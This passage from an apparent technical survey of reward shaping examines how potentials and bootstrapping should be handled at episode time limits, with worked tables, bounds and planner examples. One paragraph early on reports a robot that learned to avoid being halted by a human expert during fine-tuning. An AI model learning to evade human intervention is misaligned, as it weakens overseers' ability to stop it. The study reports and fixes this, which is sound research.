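Another remedy is to let episodes run longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) continues each episode past its nominal limit, so that the returns of the states before that limit are nearly complete. If no reward is larger than r_max, n extra steps leave at most r_max · γⁿ/(1 − γ) uncounted. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, this bound falls below 1 after 459 extra steps. The method needs no value estimate for the cut-off state, but it requires a lot of extra simulation.

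The same confusion can distort the evaluation of a finished policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes a "truncation bias" in recorded robot trials. If evaluators assume that a trial that reached the time limit would never have succeeded, they underestimate the policy, because some of those robots were still making progress.

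In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert, rather than a time limit, could halt a robot during fine-tuning, while another part of the objective kept the robot close to its earlier policy. When the program treated each halt as a termination, the robot learned to avoid being halted at the expense of its task, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even with the fine-tuning reward set to zero, because ending the episode penalized the robot by removing everything it could still have collected. Marking the halt as a truncation and bootstrapping from the state where the expert stopped the robot fixed the problem.

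## The last shaping reward at a time limit

When time runs out in an ordinary state, the last shaping reward can either include that state's potential or leave it out. Published advice seems to conflict. Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it stops after a fixed number of steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set it to zero only in the goal and the lava, and keep it for whatever cell the agent occupies when time runs out after 324 steps.

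Setting the last state's potential to zero is correct if only the rewards before the limit count, and keeping the potential is correct if the limit only resets the agent during training. The learner also has to treat the value of the last state consistently, using zero in the first case and the estimated value in the second.

### Four possible targets

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent steps from s to s′, with a task reward of 0, just as its time runs out. The potentials are Φ(s) = 4 and Φ(s′) = 5. If the episode continued, the expected return from s′ would be 6. Shaping lowers each state's value by its potential, so a learner trained on shaped rewards estimates the value of s′ as 6 − 5 = 1.

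The last shaping reward is 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5 with the potential of s′ and −4 without it. Bootstrapping adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

| Potential of s′ | Bootstrapping | Target | Error in time-unlimited task | Error in time-limited task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Yes | 1.4 | 0 | +5.4 |
| Zero | Yes | −3.1 | −4.5 | +0.9 |
| Kept | No | 0.5 | −0.9 | +4.5 |
| Zero | No | −4 | −5.4 | 0 |

The correct shaped target is the unshaped target minus Φ(s). This is 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 in the time-unlimited task and 0 − 4 = −4 in the time-limited task.

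All four targets have the form

r − Φ(s) + γ · (potential used for s′ + value used for s′).

The sum in brackets must equal the value of s′ in the original task, which is 6 if rewards after the time limit count and 0 if they don't. Keeping the potential and bootstrapping gives 5 + 1 = 6, and dropping both gives 0. Keeping only one gives 1 or 5, which is wrong in either case.

At a true ending, no later step subtracts the last potential. At a time limit, bootstrapping can subtract it, because the learned value of s′ already includes the −5 that the next step would have brought. Without bootstrapping, nothing cancels the 5, so the designer has to leave it out of the last shaping reward.

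### Why the two rules differ

Grześ's rule assumes a learner that doesn't bootstrap at the time limit. He allows an episode to end at a terminal state or at a "terminal time", and says planners and learners have to set the value of the last state to zero in either case. The return he uses also stops at step N, so he is analysing the time-limited task, for which −4 is the correct target. A designer who applies his rule in a program that bootstraps at timeouts gets −3.1 instead.

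Khabibullaev and Dandekar assume correct bootstrapping at the time limit for one of their results, so their rule belongs with a target of 1.4. They describe the end-state term left over at a timeout as a small deviation from the guarantee. If the learner's values are accurate, this deviation disappears, because the discounted value of the last state contains −γ^N Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term.

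Their own task is not clearly time-unlimited, because the reward for reaching the goal falls with the number of steps taken and is scaled to the 324-step limit. A designer who cared only about success within 324 steps could reasonably choose the time-limited version and give the agent a clock.

Other papers state the condition without separating the two tasks. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) argues that learning algorithms cannot use an infinite horizon in practice, so shaping introduces a bias through the final state. This is true of an algorithm that maximises the sum of rewards up to the cut-off, but not of one that bootstraps there, which can learn an endless task from short episodes. Bahrpeyma asks for an action-independent potential at a finite horizon, as at a terminal state, which is the right condition if the objective also stops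 at the horizon.

### What the wrong combinations encourage

Bootstrapping with a potential of zero can make an agent avoid promising states near the time limit. Suppose the agent can end either in s′, which is worth 6 and has a potential of 5, or in another state, which is worth 3 and has a potential of 1. In the time-unlimited task it should prefer s′. But the learner counts each last state as its value minus its potential, so it counts s′ as 6 − 5 = 1 and the other state as 3 − 1 = 2.

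The effect is a penalty equal to the potential of the state where time runs out. If the potential equals the true value, every last state counts as zero and bootstrapping has no effect. If potentials are negative, the penalty becomes a bonus, which is largest in the least promising states. In the original version of the corridor, an agent would receive a bonus of 0.9 × 1 for running out of time in cell 1 and only 0.9 × 0.25 in cell 4.

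The deduction at the time limit matters more the more often episodes time out. An agent that reliably reaches the goal before the limit never receives it. In a task with no ending of its own, such as walking, every successful episode runs to the limit and includes it. If the cut-off is equally likely to fall on any of 1,000 steps, the deduction averages roughly a thousandth of the potential per step, which may be small compared with the task reward.

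Keeping the potential without bootstrapping causes a different problem in the time-limited task. The agent may finish in a high-potential state instead of completing the task. Suppose it has one step left and can either complete the task for a reward of 3 or enter s′ for no reward. Completing the task is better, but the kept potential adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for entering s′, so the agent enters s′.

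The agent may also waste moves on a goal it cannot reach. In the grid where Pardo and colleagues give a reward of −1 for each move, an agent four moves from a goal with three steps left should stay put. But if the potential is kept at the time limit, and each move towards the goal raises it by clearly more than 1, the agent earns more shaped reward by walking.

The remaining errors in the table come from using one task's correct target for the other task. Shaping doesn't change their size, because it is still consistent with the value.

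The code that adds shaping is often separate from the learner, so the two can accidentally treat a time limit differently. If the shaping code sets the potential to zero at every ending but the learner sets the value to zero only at terminations, the learner still bootstraps at a time limit, but the potential there is zero. If the learner uses the old combined signal and the shaping code uses the new separate ones, the potential is kept at a time limit but the value is set to zero. A designer who adds shaping to existing code should therefore check which signal that code uses.

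A single factor for both parts prevents the mismatch:

target = r − Φ(s) + γ · (1 − terminated) · (Φ(s′) + V′(s′)),

where V′ is the learned value in the shaped task. If the environment reports a time limit as termination in a time-limited task and as truncation in a time-unlimited one, this line gives the correct target in both.

### The potential as a substitute for the future

In the time-unlimited task, keeping the potential without bootstrapping gives an error of only −0.9, compared with −5.4 for dropping both. The reason is that the potential takes the place of the missing value. Pardo and colleagues write the value of a state n steps before the cut-off as

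V(s) = E[rewards until the cut-off + γⁿ V(s_N)],

where the rewards are discounted as usual. The shaped return over the same steps is

rewards until the cut-off + γⁿ Φ(s_N) − Φ(s).

The only differences are the −Φ(s) term, which the agent's next action cannot change, and the use of Φ(s_N) in place of V(s_N). This substitution causes an error of γⁿ(Φ(s_N) − V(s_N)), which is zero if the potential equals the true value and 0.9 × (5 − 6) = −0.9 here.

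The potential then has to be a reasonable estimate of future reward, on the same scale. Ranking the states correctly may not be enough. In the corridor, cell 4 has a true value of 1 but a distance-based potential of −0.25. Keeping that potential counts a timeout in cell 4 as a loss, although the agent was one step from the goal. Setting it to zero would be closer to the true value.

*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) gives a bound for a related method, which uses an estimate of an expert's value as the potential and optimises shaped rewards over the next k steps from every state. If the potential differs from the optimal value by ε, the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most the order of ε · γ^k/(1 − γ^k). At γ = 0.9, the factor multiplying ε is 9 for one step and about 0.54 for ten. The bound does not carry over directly to a time limit, because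 this method always looks k steps ahead, whereas the number of steps left before a time limit shrinks as the agent acts.

### Methods that use whole-episode returns

Some algorithms average complete returns and never bootstrap. REINFORCE, for example, makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. In a time-limited task, the last potential should be zero for these algorithms, so that shaping changes every return from state s by exactly −Φ(s). The agent still needs the current time as an input.

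In a time-unlimited task, the sum stops too early, and the best correction is to add an estimated value for the last state. Suppose the agent is in a state with potential 2, three steps before the cut-off. It receives no task reward on the way and ends in s′. The possible shaped returns are

- 0.729 × (5 + 1) − 2 ≈ 2.37 with the potential kept and the learned value of 1 added,
- 0.729 × 5 − 2 ≈ 1.65 with the potential alone, and
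- −2 with neither.

The correct number is 2.37, because a value of 6 discounted over three steps is about 4.37. If the program has no value estimate, keeping a well-scaled potential is a reasonable second choice. Adding the learned value but dropping the potential gives about −1.27, which is worse than using the potential alone.

The cut-off affects these returns less when more steps remain, because γⁿ is smaller. A one-step learner instead incurs the full error on the last step, however long the episode is, and then passes it back through the value estimates of earlier states.

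### Actor-critic methods

In actor-critic methods such as PPO, the actor is the policy that trains alongside the critic. It learns from the advantage of each action, which is the action's Q-value minus the value of the state. Many programs estimate the advantage by the method in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), usually called GAE. It starts from the one-step error

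δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adds up the errors from the current step onwards, multiplying each by γλ once for every step of delay. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate relies on later steps rather than on the critic.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping leaves this estimate unchanged if the critic has learned V′ = V − Φ. The shaped error is

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

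= r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ.

Both potentials cancel on every step, so the whole sum is the same as without shaping. They give three conditions for this to hold exactly:

- The potential must be zero in terminal states. The program uses a value of zero there, so a nonzero potential would leave γΦ(s′) in the error.
- The learner must bootstrap correctly at the time limit. If it does not, the value that should cancel γΦ(s′) is missing.
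- The rewards must not be normalised. Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their scale. A fixed divisor would rescale all the errors equally, but a running one changes during training, and shaping affects it.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar normalised rewards in their own experiments, so the identity was only approximate there.

In the numerical example, suppose the true value of s is 5.4, so that the last step turned out as expected and the error should be 0. With a zero potential and bootstrapping, the error is −4.5. With a kept potential and no bootstrapping, it is −0.9. In both cases, the actor would learn to avoid an action that was no worse than usual.

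GAE also spreads the error to earlier actions. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the settings of the lava experiments, an error on the last step adds 54% of its size to the advantage estimate ten steps earlier.

A designer who supplies the value at a cut-off by hand must take it from a critic trained on the shaped reward. If it came from a critic trained only on the task reward, the bracket in the example would contain 5 + 6 = 11 instead of 6.

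Zehnder distinguishes the boundaries between blocks of experience from real episode endings. These boundaries need no special potential, because the episode continues and the first step of the next block subtracts the potential that the last step added. Setting the potential to zero at the end of each block would impose the same penalty as at a timeout, and much more often.

Even when the code is correct, the result depends on how well the critic has learned V − Φ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar computed the potential from the full map, but their critic saw only a small area around the agent. Such a critic may not be able to distinguish a cell near the goal from a similar-looking cell far away. At a timeout, the shaping reward then contains the exact potential but the bootstrapped value contains only a rough average, and the difference remains in the error. They suggest that a critic with a small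 view may fail to learn V − Φ, and that this is one possible reason some agents walked in loops, but they did not test it.

### Potentials that depend on time

A potential can also fall to zero gradually as the limit approaches. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extend the shaping reward to potentials that change over time:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The step into a state and the step out of it use the same number, so the potentials still cancel. Over N steps the shaping rewards add up to γ^N Φ(s_N, t_N) − Φ(s_0, t_0), and a schedule that makes every potential zero at the limit removes the end-state term.

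Grześ's rule is the abrupt version of this. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* points out that the rule makes the potential time-dependent, since the potential has its usual value on every step but the last, when it is zero. Suppose an agent waits for four steps in a state with potential 4, with γ = 0.9, and the episode then ends. The table compares Grześ's rule with a potential that falls by 1 on each step.

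| Step | Shaping reward, abrupt drop | Shaping reward, gradual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4 | −4 | −1 |
| Discounted total | −4 | −4 |

Both schedules take back the initial 4 in full, but the gradual one avoids a large jump on the last step. However, it shrinks the differences in potential between states as the episode goes on, so it gives weaker guidance late in the episode.

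For a time-limited task, the ideal potential is the optimal value given the steps remaining, which is already zero at the limit. In the corridor, cell 3 would have a potential of 0.9 with two or more steps left and 0 with one, because one step is too few to reach G. A straight-line fade is a crude approximation to this, and a designer who knows roughly how long the task takes can approximate it more closely.

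Under either schedule, the agent must observe the remaining time, because its shaped values depend on it. Bahrpeyma notes that adding time to the state is enough when the potential follows a schedule fixed in advance. The schedule is then an ordinary fixed potential over states that include a clock, and Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values holds again if the Q-table also includes the clock. Devlin and Kudenko prove that the equivalence fails for potentials that change during training, because initial values cannot reflect later changes.

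A fade to zero is a poor choice for a time-unlimited task. The learned value at the limit would have to be the full 6 instead of 1, but no training step starts at the limit, so a learner with a clock never updates that value.

The 2012 proof sums over an infinite sequence of steps, so it contains no condition on the last potential. Bahrpeyma adds such a condition when restating the theorem.

The experiments could not have revealed the gap. In one, Devlin and Kudenko trained agents without discounting in a maze with rewards of −1 per step and 100 at the goal, and a reset after 1,000 steps. Each state the agent entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. Over 100 repetitions, the agents still learned the shortest route of 41 steps. But this potential averages 25 wherever the episode ends, so no policy could gain by choosing its last state. A second potential, random between 0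 and the distance to the goal, was always zero at the goal. It could be positive at the reset, but by then the agent had lost 1,000 in task rewards.

They also gave random potentials to two agents in a version of the coordination game. The mismatch state's potential was between 35 and 50, and every other state's was between 0 and 15. If episodes had stopped at the payoff, a mismatch would have averaged about 32 and a match about 17 at their γ of 0.99. The agents never settled on a mismatch, but they made 30 action choices per episode, so apparently they kept acting after the payoff and later steps subtracted the potential.

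### Choosing the last potential

A designer can settle the last potential as follows.

1. Decide whether rewards after the time limit count. If they do not, give the agent the remaining time as an input.
2. At a true ending, set both the potential and the value of the last state to zero. Do the same if the agent reaches a terminal state on the very step on which time runs out.
3. At a timeout in a time-limited task, also set both to zero.
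4. At a timeout in a time-unlimited task, keep the potential and bootstrap from the shaped value of the same state.
5. If a time-unlimited task has to be trained without value estimates, keep the potential only if it is a fair estimate of the return still to come.

In step 4, the shaping code needs the state before the reset, just as Sabatini and colleagues' learner does for bootstrapping. If the code computes Φ(s′) from the first state of the new episode, it gives every timeout the potential of a starting state, however close the agent was to the goal. If the learner also takes the value from that state, the errors combine into a consistent but wrong target, which treats running out of time as a return to the start without penalty.

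Most mistakes are visible in a log of the shaping rewards. The check for each episode is to multiply the shaping reward on the k-th step by γ^(k−1), add up the results and then add Φ(s_0). The total should be 0 after a true ending or a timeout in a time-limited task, and γ^N Φ(s_N) after a timeout in a time-unlimited task. Other totals indicate specific faults.

| Remainder | Likely fault |
|---|---|
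| γ^N Φ(s_N) after a true ending | The terminal state kept its potential |
| γ^(N−1) Φ(s_{N−1}) | The last step has no shaping reward |
| γ^N times a starting state's potential, after a timeout | The code used the state after the reset |
| Varies with the path taken | The shaping code uses the wrong discount factor, or the bonus is not potential-based |

In the corridor with Φ(G) = 1, the shaping rewards on the walk from cell 2 added up to 1.479. Adding Φ(s_0) = −0.75 gives 0.729, which is 0.9³ × 1, so the test correctly shows that the goal kept its potential.

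The sum must be discounted. Khabibullaev and Dandekar logged undiscounted sums and found totals of 2.05 to 2.50 for episodes that timed out under the straight-line potential. The discounted total for such an episode is close to 1, so checking the undiscounted sum would make correct code look faulty. The excess comes from the same small per-step bonus that rewarded standing still.

They also tried a bonus that rewarded every move toward the goal without penalizing moves away from it. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. By their calculation, an agent that moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells could collect a discounted total of about 2, so the test would have flagged this bonus as well.

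The designer should run the test on the shaping rewards before any normalisation, and with a very short time limit. At γ = 0.99, a mistake of 0.5 in the last potential changes the sum by only 0.02 after 324 steps, but by 0.48 after five.

You can't tell from a log of rewards whether the learner bootstraps, so that needs a separate check, which can use the numbers from the start of this section. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0, potentials of 4 and 5 and a learned value of 1, the training code should compute a target of 1.4 at a timeout in a time-unlimited task and −4 in a time-limited one.

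## How long an episode must be for the term to fade

For γ below 1, discounting shrinks the end-state term γ^N Φ(s_N) with every step, so a long enough time limit can make an uncorrected term too small to change which policy is best. The length needed depends on γ, the size of the potentials and how close the competing policies are in return. A long limit doesn't help if the agent can end the episode early.

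### How fast the term shrinks

The table gives γ^N, the factor that multiplies the last potential.

| Steps N | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 324 | about 0 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 1 |

For the factor to fall below 1%, an episode needs 44 steps at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999.

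The term shrinks this way only if the last potential stays about the same size. If the potential keeps growing with episode length, the term can grow for a while despite the discount. Suppose a walking robot's potential is the distance it has covered, at one unit per step. At γ = 0.99 the term is then N · 0.99^N, which rises to about 37 at step 100 and is still above 12 at step 324.

Without discounting, the term does not fade, however long the episode. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, uses γ = 1, so its proof of policy invariance requires a potential of zero in the terminal state. Its potential is the correctness of the answer that a probe obtains at a given point in the agent's reasoning, and its extra reward is the potential after the tool is used minus the potential before. A later step must therefore subtract the last potential. If a program added only the difference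 across the tool use, the agent would keep the later potential in full.

In the lava grid, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the term is usually negligible. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that it changes the difference between any two policies' returns by at most 2 · 0.04 times the largest absolute potential. The factor of 2 covers the case where one policy ends at a positive potential and the other at a negative one. The distance potentials used here are never positive, so half that bound is enough. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps has a discounted task reward of about 0.78, which is far larger. But an agent that needs 320 steps has a discounted reward of only 0.0045, so the term can outweigh the reward for a late success. The term does no harm here because it penalises timeouts and so favours reaching the goal.

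The term fades only relative to rewards that arrive earlier. Suppose the agent walks 1,000 steps before reaching Grześ's choice between g1 and g2. Discounting shrinks the task reward of 100 and both potentials by the same factor, so the agent still prefers g1 whenever γ is above 0.101.

### A horizon that preserves the ranking

Eck and colleagues' earlier result for planners covered only the limit of an infinite horizon. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues calculate a number of steps that is enough for the term to fade. Their proof assumes that every episode lasts exactly H steps, that potentials lie between 0 and Φ_max, and that rewards lie between 0 and r_max. It compares the shaped return over H steps with the original return over an infinite horizon.

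Suppose policy A has a higher original value than policy B. Two things can put B ahead in the shaped, shortened task:

- B may end in a state with potential Φ_max and A in a state with potential 0. This is worth up to γ^H Φ_max to B.
- A may owe its lead to rewards after step H. These are worth at most γ^H r_max/(1 − γ).

A stays ahead if its lead is larger than the sum of the two. Solving for H gives Theorem 4.2, by which shaping preserves the order of all policies if

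H > log_γ [Δ / (Φ_max + r_max/(1 − γ))].

Here Δ is the smallest difference in value between any two policies of unequal value, and the logarithm is the number of factors of γ needed to shrink 1 to the number in brackets. Corollary 4.3 requires only that the optimal policy stay optimal, so its Δ is the difference in value between the best policy and the second-best.

For γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.1, and potentials and rewards of at most 1, the denominator is 1 + 100 = 101. The bracket is then about 0.00099, and 0.99^H first falls below this at H = 689.

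The next table varies the gap. The third column sets Φ_max to 0, so it includes only the missing rewards, and the last column includes only the end-state term.

| Gap | Steps by Corollary 4.3 | Steps without shaping | Steps for the end-state term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 459 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 689 | 688 | 230 |
| 0.01 | 918 | 917 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1,147 | 1,146 | 688 |

Shaping accounts for only one of the 689 steps required. The rest are needed because a short episode misses later rewards, which could mislead an agent even without shaping. Potentials of up to 100 would raise the requirement to only 757 steps.

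The required horizon grows as the gap narrows because a smaller end-state term can then reverse the order. At γ = 0.99, each tenfold narrowing adds about 229 steps. Gaps are often narrow because two policies differ only late in the episode. If A's whole lead is a reward of 1 at step 500, its discounted value is less than 0.007, and the time limit must be far beyond that step.

Theorem 4.2 has a technical problem when policies can choose actions at random. A policy that copies A but very occasionally takes a worse action can have a value arbitrarily close to A's, so Δ is zero and the required horizon is infinite. The corollary has the same problem because there is no second-best policy. Both results make sense if the comparison includes only policies that always take the same action in the same state. Canonaco and colleagues call the condition for the full ordering very restrictive.

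The inequality is more useful as a limit on the damage. A policy that is best in the shaped H-step task falls short of the original optimum by at most

γ^H · (Φ_max + r_max/(1 − γ)).

With the numbers above, this is 3.9 at 324 steps, 0.1 at 689 and 0.004 at 1,000. It needs no second-best policy.

Neither result holds for a task that can end early. In the two-goal example at γ = 0.99, the rewards are at most 100, the potentials are at most 1,000 and the gap is 100, so the formula gives 468 steps. Setting the time limit to 468 has no effect if the episode ends when the agent reaches g1 on its first step. The bound applies only if the program keeps the agent in g1 for the remaining steps, during which the shaping rewards cancel all but about 9 of the 1,000.

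### Goals reached in time

Theorem 4.1 states that, in tasks whose only reward is for reaching a goal, shaping with any bounded potential preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within H steps. Canonaco and colleagues conclude that designers of such tasks can ignore the end-state term, and therefore do not need an earlier method that trains a second learner on unshaped rewards. However, the proof in the appendix relies on assumptions that are not stated in the theorem.

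A bounded potential can still reward delay if it is negative enough at the goal, as in the corridor. With a goal reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and Φ(G) = −3, arriving on step 10 gives a shaped return of −1.80 (omitting the starting potential) and arriving on step 20 gives −1.63, so the slower policy wins. The proof takes for granted that a faster policy also has the larger end-state term, which requires a positive potential at the goal. (Zero works too, since the term is then absent.)

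The theorem as stated also fails when two goals have different potentials. If the agent can reach a goal with potential 0 on step 10 or a goal with potential 10 on step 20, the totals are 0.91 and 9.0, respectively.

The proof excludes this case by "Assuming the potential will be maximal in the goal". All goals then have the same potential, and no other state has a higher one. If this potential is also non-negative, the conclusion holds for policies that are certain either to reach the goal in time or to miss it. Even arriving on the last step gives γ^(H−1) + γ^H Φ(G), which is more than γ^H Φ(s_H) for any final state s_H.

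Shaping can misrank policies that reach the goal only some of the time, even when the potential is highest at the goal. Suppose the goal has a potential of 10. Policy A reaches it on the last step with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends at a potential of 0. Policy B reaches it on the last step with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends at a potential of 9. A is better in the original task. After dividing out the common discount, the shaped returns are about 6.5 for A and 9.9 for B, so shaping ranks B higher.

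### Waiting beside the goal

The assumption about the goal fails when the potential rises towards the goal but is zero at the goal itself. This shape arises naturally when a designer uses positive potentials and sets them to zero only at true terminal states. If the learner also treats the time limit as an ending and does not bootstrap there, waiting for the time limit can give a higher return than reaching the goal.

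Suppose γ is 0.99, the limit is 100 steps, and the potential is 10 in the cell beside the goal and 0 at the goal. An agent that enters the goal on step 20 for a reward of 1 gets a discounted reward of 0.99^19, or about 0.83. An agent that stops in the cell beside the goal and waits for the limit gets no task reward, but its end-state term is 0.99^100 · 10, or about 3.66. Both agents have the same starting potential, so the waiting agent does better.

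Read literally, Theorem 4.1 does not cover the waiting agent, because that agent never reaches the goal. The broader conclusion that the shaped problem is equivalent to the original is wrong for this agent.

For a goal reward R on step n, a limit of T steps and a potential P beside the goal, reaching the goal wins if

R · γ^(n−1) > P · γ^T, or P < R / γ^(T−n+1).

In the example, the potential must be below 1/0.99^81, or about 2.26. The threshold rises with the time limit.

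| Time limit | Value of waiting at potential 10 | Potential below which reaching the goal wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.05 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 3.66 | 2.26 |
| 324 | 0.39 | 21.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | about 19,000 |

A potential of 10 becomes harmless at a limit of 249 steps, but only for an agent that can arrive on step 20. With k steps left, an agent beside the goal can enter, which is worth 1, or wait, which is worth 10 · 0.99^k. Waiting is better if k is 229 or less. An agent that can track time would therefore enter the goal early in a long episode but wait beside it later.

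The condition is strictest when the agent reaches the goal on the last step, so that n = T. It then becomes P < R/γ, where R/γ is about 1.01 for a reward of 1. If no potential exceeds the goal reward, reaching the goal in time is better than waiting anywhere, whatever the time limit. The optimal value function meets this condition, since its value beside the goal is 1.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's raised potential has the risky shape, since it is 0.917 beside the goal and 0 at it. Their goal reward also falls from nearly 1 to 0.1 over the episode. Without bootstrapping, an agent that first stood beside the goal after 231 steps would do slightly better to wait for the time limit than to enter the goal, although the return is only about 0.035 either way. Correct bootstrapping removes the incentive to wait.

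### The 8-rooms experiment

Canonaco and colleagues tested their conclusion in a grid of eight rooms, where the agent must walk from the top-left room to a goal in the right-most one. They first solved a simplified map with one state per room, in which each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and used the resulting values as potentials in the full grid. The agent trained there with Q-learning for 300,000 steps, with γ = 0.98, a limit of 70 steps per episode and a 4% chance that a random move would replace the chosen one.

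Over 10 runs, this single shaped learner outperformed the method with a second, unshaped learner. Keeping the end-state term evidently did not stop the shaped learner from learning the task.

The term had not faded by the end of a 70-step episode, since 0.98^70 is 0.24. For a gap of 0.1, with potentials and rewards of at most 1, Corollary 4.3 would require 309 steps. The experiment therefore depends on the goal argument of Theorem 4.1. That argument applies directly if the goal has the highest potential, apart from the small chance that a good policy slips too often to reach the goal in time.

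*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, the source of the task, defines the value of a goal as zero, so the goal may instead have a potential of zero. The appendix's assumption then fails, but the potentials are small enough for reaching the goal to still give more than waiting next to it. With a reward of 1 for entering the goal, the neighbouring room in the simplified map has a value of 0.9/0.91, or about 0.99. Waiting there until the time limit gives about 0.240, while reaching the goal on the last step gives 0.98^69, or about 0.248.

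The result is thus good evidence that the end-state term can be harmless in a goal task with modest potentials. It is weaker evidence for Canonaco and colleagues' explanation that the single learner did better because shaping introduces no bias in such tasks. A learner trained on shaped rewards gets a useful signal at every step, whereas the second learner in the other method learns from the goal reward alone. That difference could by itself explain the faster learning. The comparison also has no condition in which the last potential is zero.

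The same paper reports large gains from shaping in three Atari games, but these results don't test the theorems. For example, the programs give no shaping reward when the agent stands still, and in Q\*Bert they replace some shaping rewards of zero with 0.1, so the potentials of intermediate states no longer cancel. In Venture, a treasure-hunting game, they also multiply the shaping reward by 1,000. With exact shaping at the γ of 0.99 used there, that factor would add about 687 steps to the time the end-state term takes to fade to a given size.

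## When designers keep the end-state term on purpose

The zero-terminal rule preserves the best policy, but some programs need the end-state term. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead benefits from shaping only through this term, and an agent that rarely reaches its goal may learn faster if a failed episode scores higher the closer it ends to the goal. Keeping the term introduces a bias that designers then have to limit or remove.

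### Scoring the leaves of a search tree

A planning agent has a model of its task. Before each move it simulates possible futures to a fixed depth d, takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again. The simulated futures form a tree, and the states at depth d are its leaves. By the same cancellation as in an episode, the shaped return of a plan is

rewards over d steps + γ^d Φ(s_d) − Φ(s_0).

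All plans start from the current state, so the planner maximises the d-step return plus γ^d Φ(s_d), which is the same as scoring each leaf with Φ. Programmers call this leaf evaluation, and Claude Shannon proposed it for chess in 1950.

Suppose an agent in cell 1 of the corridor looks two steps ahead, with γ = 0.9 and the original potentials. G is four steps away, so no two-step plan earns any task reward.

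| Plan | Last cell | Shaped return, leaf potential kept | Shaped return, leaf potential zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 3 | 0.595 | 1 |
| Left, right | 2 | 0.393 | 1 |
| Right, left | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Left, left | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |

With the leaf potentials, the agent goes right. Without them all four plans tie, and shaping has no effect.

The depth limit resembles a time limit in a time-unlimited task, because the agent keeps acting after the d steps. In both cases, the last potential should be on the same scale as the reward still to come. True terminal states inside the tree still need a potential of zero.

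Grześ writes that planning requires a nonzero potential at the end, but his conclusion lists UCT, a planning algorithm, among the programs that should set it to zero. A designer who followed the conclusion would add the same constant to every simulated future and get no benefit from the potential.

Replanning can make a badly scaled potential more harmful than it would be in a single episode. Suppose an agent next to a goal worth 1 can stay where it is, and plans two steps ahead with γ = 0.9. If its cell has a potential of 2 and the goal has a potential of 0, entering the goal is worth 1 and waiting for two steps is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. The agent waits, then makes the same choice each time it replans, so it never enters the goal.

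### Where leaf scores fall short

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved that every leaf score has an equivalent potential-based reward and vice versa. They then asked whether a designer could do better with rewards of any form.

Unrestricted rewards can express more than potential-based shaping. If two paths lead from the same start to the same leaf in the same number of steps, potential-based shaping adds the same amount to both, while an unrestricted reward can favour one because of a state along the way.

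The extra freedom doesn't help a planner that searches every branch and computes exact averages. Its only error comes from leaving out rewards beyond the leaves, and leaf scores equal to V\* correct that completely. Practical planners make other errors higher up in the tree. Sparse Sampling, for example, tries only a few randomly chosen outcomes of each action, so its estimates are noisy. They also tend to be too high, because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates at each level. UCT's averages include early simulated runs with poor actions.

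Sorg and colleagues tested both planners in random 5-by-5 mazes with eight pits. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start. A gradient method adjusted either a leaf score for each state or an unrestricted reward for each transition, so as to raise the reward the agent actually collected.

For Sparse Sampling with two sampled outcomes per action, the unrestricted rewards did better at every depth from 1 to 4, averaged over 100 trials. Exact V\* scores worked better at depth 1 than at depth 3, presumably because a deeper tree adds more sampling error than it removes. With UCT, unrestricted rewards made the agent's behaviour close to optimal at every depth tested, up to 15. Tuned leaf scores at depth 5 beat exact V\* scores, so the best potential for a flawed planner need not be the true value.

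These results show that a designer can gain more from extra rewards than the end-state term provides. But the unrestricted rewards compensate for one planner's errors, and they aren't guaranteed to suit another planner or a learner.

### Planning with uncertain beliefs

Short search depths are especially common when the agent cannot observe the full state, as in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent then has to plan over beliefs, which assign a probability to every possible state, and the search tree branches on possible observations as well as actions. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) gave potentials to beliefs instead of states. A belief's potential can average the potentials of the possible states, measure how certain the agent is, or rank beliefs in the order the agent should reach them.

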